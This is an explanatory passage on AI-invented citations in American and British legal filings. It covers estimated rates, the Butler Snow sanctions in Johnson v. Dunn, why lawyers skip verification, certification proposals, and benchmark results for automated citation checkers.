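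*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits and other cases filed since January 2023, for a rough rate of one in 41,000. Many of those 40 million probably involved no AI. If AI had helped with one in 20 of them, the documented rate would be about one in 2,000 AI-assisted cases. Both rates exclude errors that nobody caught.

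Many lawyers who use AI for research probably check its citations, though nobody knows what share. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from early versions were false. The share fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At 6.57%, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one false one, if the errors are independent. If lawyers routinely filed such drafts unchecked, there would probably be far more than 587 documented cases, unless judges and opponents missed nearly all of them.

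A random sample of filings would give a better answer. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) used a similar method for scientific papers, comparing those written before and after language models appeared by the share of their references that matched no known work. The earlier share matters because people make citation errors too. Liu and colleagues' software found more than ten in briefs written before ChatGPT existed.

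### How checking broke down at Butler Snow

*Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) gives the clearest account of a failure inside a firm with a written policy. Butler Snow, a large firm, was defending the former head of Alabama's prison system. In June 2023, the month of the *Mata* decision, the firm had emailed all its lawyers to warn that AI output could look well researched but be completely wrong. Lawyers needed written permission from their practice group head to use AI for research, and had to check the results fully.

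In May 2025, the firm filed two motions containing five false citations. Three lawyers handled the second motion before it went to the court.

| Lawyer | What he did | Why he didn't check the citations |
|---|---|---|
| The partner who revised the draft | Added citations from ChatGPT and returned the draft at about 2:45 a.m. on a Sunday | He knew the policy but didn't follow it |
| The head of the practice group | Skimmed the facts and headings, and approved the draft within about 15 minutes | The partner had already reviewed it |
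| The lawyer who wrote the first draft | Added the partner's changes, corrected grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motion | He didn't normally check citations that his supervisors added |

The firm's habits were meant to catch junior lawyers' mistakes, but a senior lawyer made this one. The permission rule didn't help, because the head of the practice group had never received a request to use ChatGPT. The prisoner's lawyers spotted the false citations, and the judge confirmed the problem with her own searches.

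The rule had plainly reached the partner, who didn't follow it. Such lapses may have been rare at the firm. Butler Snow paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving its lawyers, and that firm found no other invented ones. This is one of the few counts of invented citations that includes the total number checked, though it doesn't show how often the lawyers had used AI.

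The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She wrote that modest fines weren't deterring anyone and have little effect when a client keeps the lawyer on, as Alabama's attorney general had done. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that the judge didn't punish the firm, which she said had "acted reasonably" to prevent the misconduct.

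EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* uses the case to argue for more calibrated sanctions. Removing the lawyer who wrote the first draft looks harsh because he never used ChatGPT, but he signed both motions, and punishing everyone responsible gives each of them a reason not to rely on the others. Butler Snow promised to check every citation before filing, no matter who had added it.

A second check can also miss AI errors. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, apologized to a bankruptcy court for AI-invented material in a motion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the firm's letter. The firm required its lawyers to complete two tracked training modules before using AI tools, and taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything." Lawyers working on the motion broke the firm's policy anyway,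 and a separate review of citations missed the errors, which the opposing firm found.

### Why lawyers skip the check

Ignorance explains some of the early cases. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes lawyers who said they hadn't known AI could invent material, or had thought of it as a legal database. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for lawyers who have already been caught. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one with four in 30 days. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a "corrected" one that contained more.

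People may also use AI without thinking of it as AI. A British prosecutor cited an invented case that apparently came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A lawyer who knows the rule about ChatGPT may not think to apply it to a search page.

Lawyers often blame a lack of time, and Liu and colleagues cite three cases in which they did. The Butler Snow partner returned his draft at an hour that fits this explanation. But lawyers were busy long before they had chatbots, and people facing punishment have a reason to offer a sympathetic excuse.

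A more specific explanation is that lawyers trust fluent text. A citation with a case name, a court and a page number used to suggest that someone had found the case. When a language model writes the citation, those details may show only that the model can imitate the format. One false citation in the Butler Snow motions included a precise database number, which belonged to a case about an injury at sea. Charlotin told Michigan Public that AI is "too good — but not perfect." At an error rate of 1.23%, a lawyer who checked 20 citations would find nothing wrong about 78% of the time. After several clean briefs, the lawyer could easily see the next check as a waste of an hour. Court records can't confirm this, because they rarely describe the briefs that lawyers checked properly.

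The evidence that vendors oversold their tools is stronger, because researchers have tested the tools. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in AI tools made for legal research. Pfefferkorn notes that such tools had been marketed as avoiding invented material, or even as being free of it. Vaquill found that, of the 117 American lawyer cases that name a tool, about 57 involve ChatGPT or a related model and 30 to 40 involve a product sold to lawyers. These figures don't show which is safer, because we don't know how many lawyers use each product.

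### Certification rules and automatic checks

Several authorities want lawyers to make an explicit promise. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a Texas proposal under which anyone who signs a filing would declare that its citations and quotations aren't fabricated. One federal appeals court considered and rejected a certification rule for AI, while another imposed a two-year certification requirement on a firm it had sanctioned. No published trial appears to have tested whether such promises work. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign and then file false citations anyway. A lawyer's signature already certifies the filing, so a second promise mostly serves as a reminder, and reminders brought only modest gains in medicine.

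Researchers have tested automatic checking, though not in a working court. Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short legal texts, most of them excerpts from real briefs, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors in the test portion, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the set contained errors. Real filings almost certainly contain far fewer, so a larger share of the warnings there would be false alarms.

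Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that checking only whether a case exists is easier, because it takes a database lookup. Most of the models tested found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases. But the free American databases are incomplete. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, the main free collection, couldn't find, and one model wrongly flagged 65.9% of them. A court would therefore do better to ask the filer for a copy of the missing case than to reject the document automatically.

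Looking up citations at filing would probably help people without lawyers most, since few can pay for a commercial database and professional guidance rarely reaches them. They may also have more citations to check. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that, among complaints not written on a standard form, those that appeared to involve AI had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. A court that ran the lookup on every document would also learn what share of filings cite cases that can't be found. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* advertises citation screening to courts but gives no results.

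Checking that a cited case exists wouldn't catch false claims about it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The next day, the other side's lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected version. The lawyer had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.
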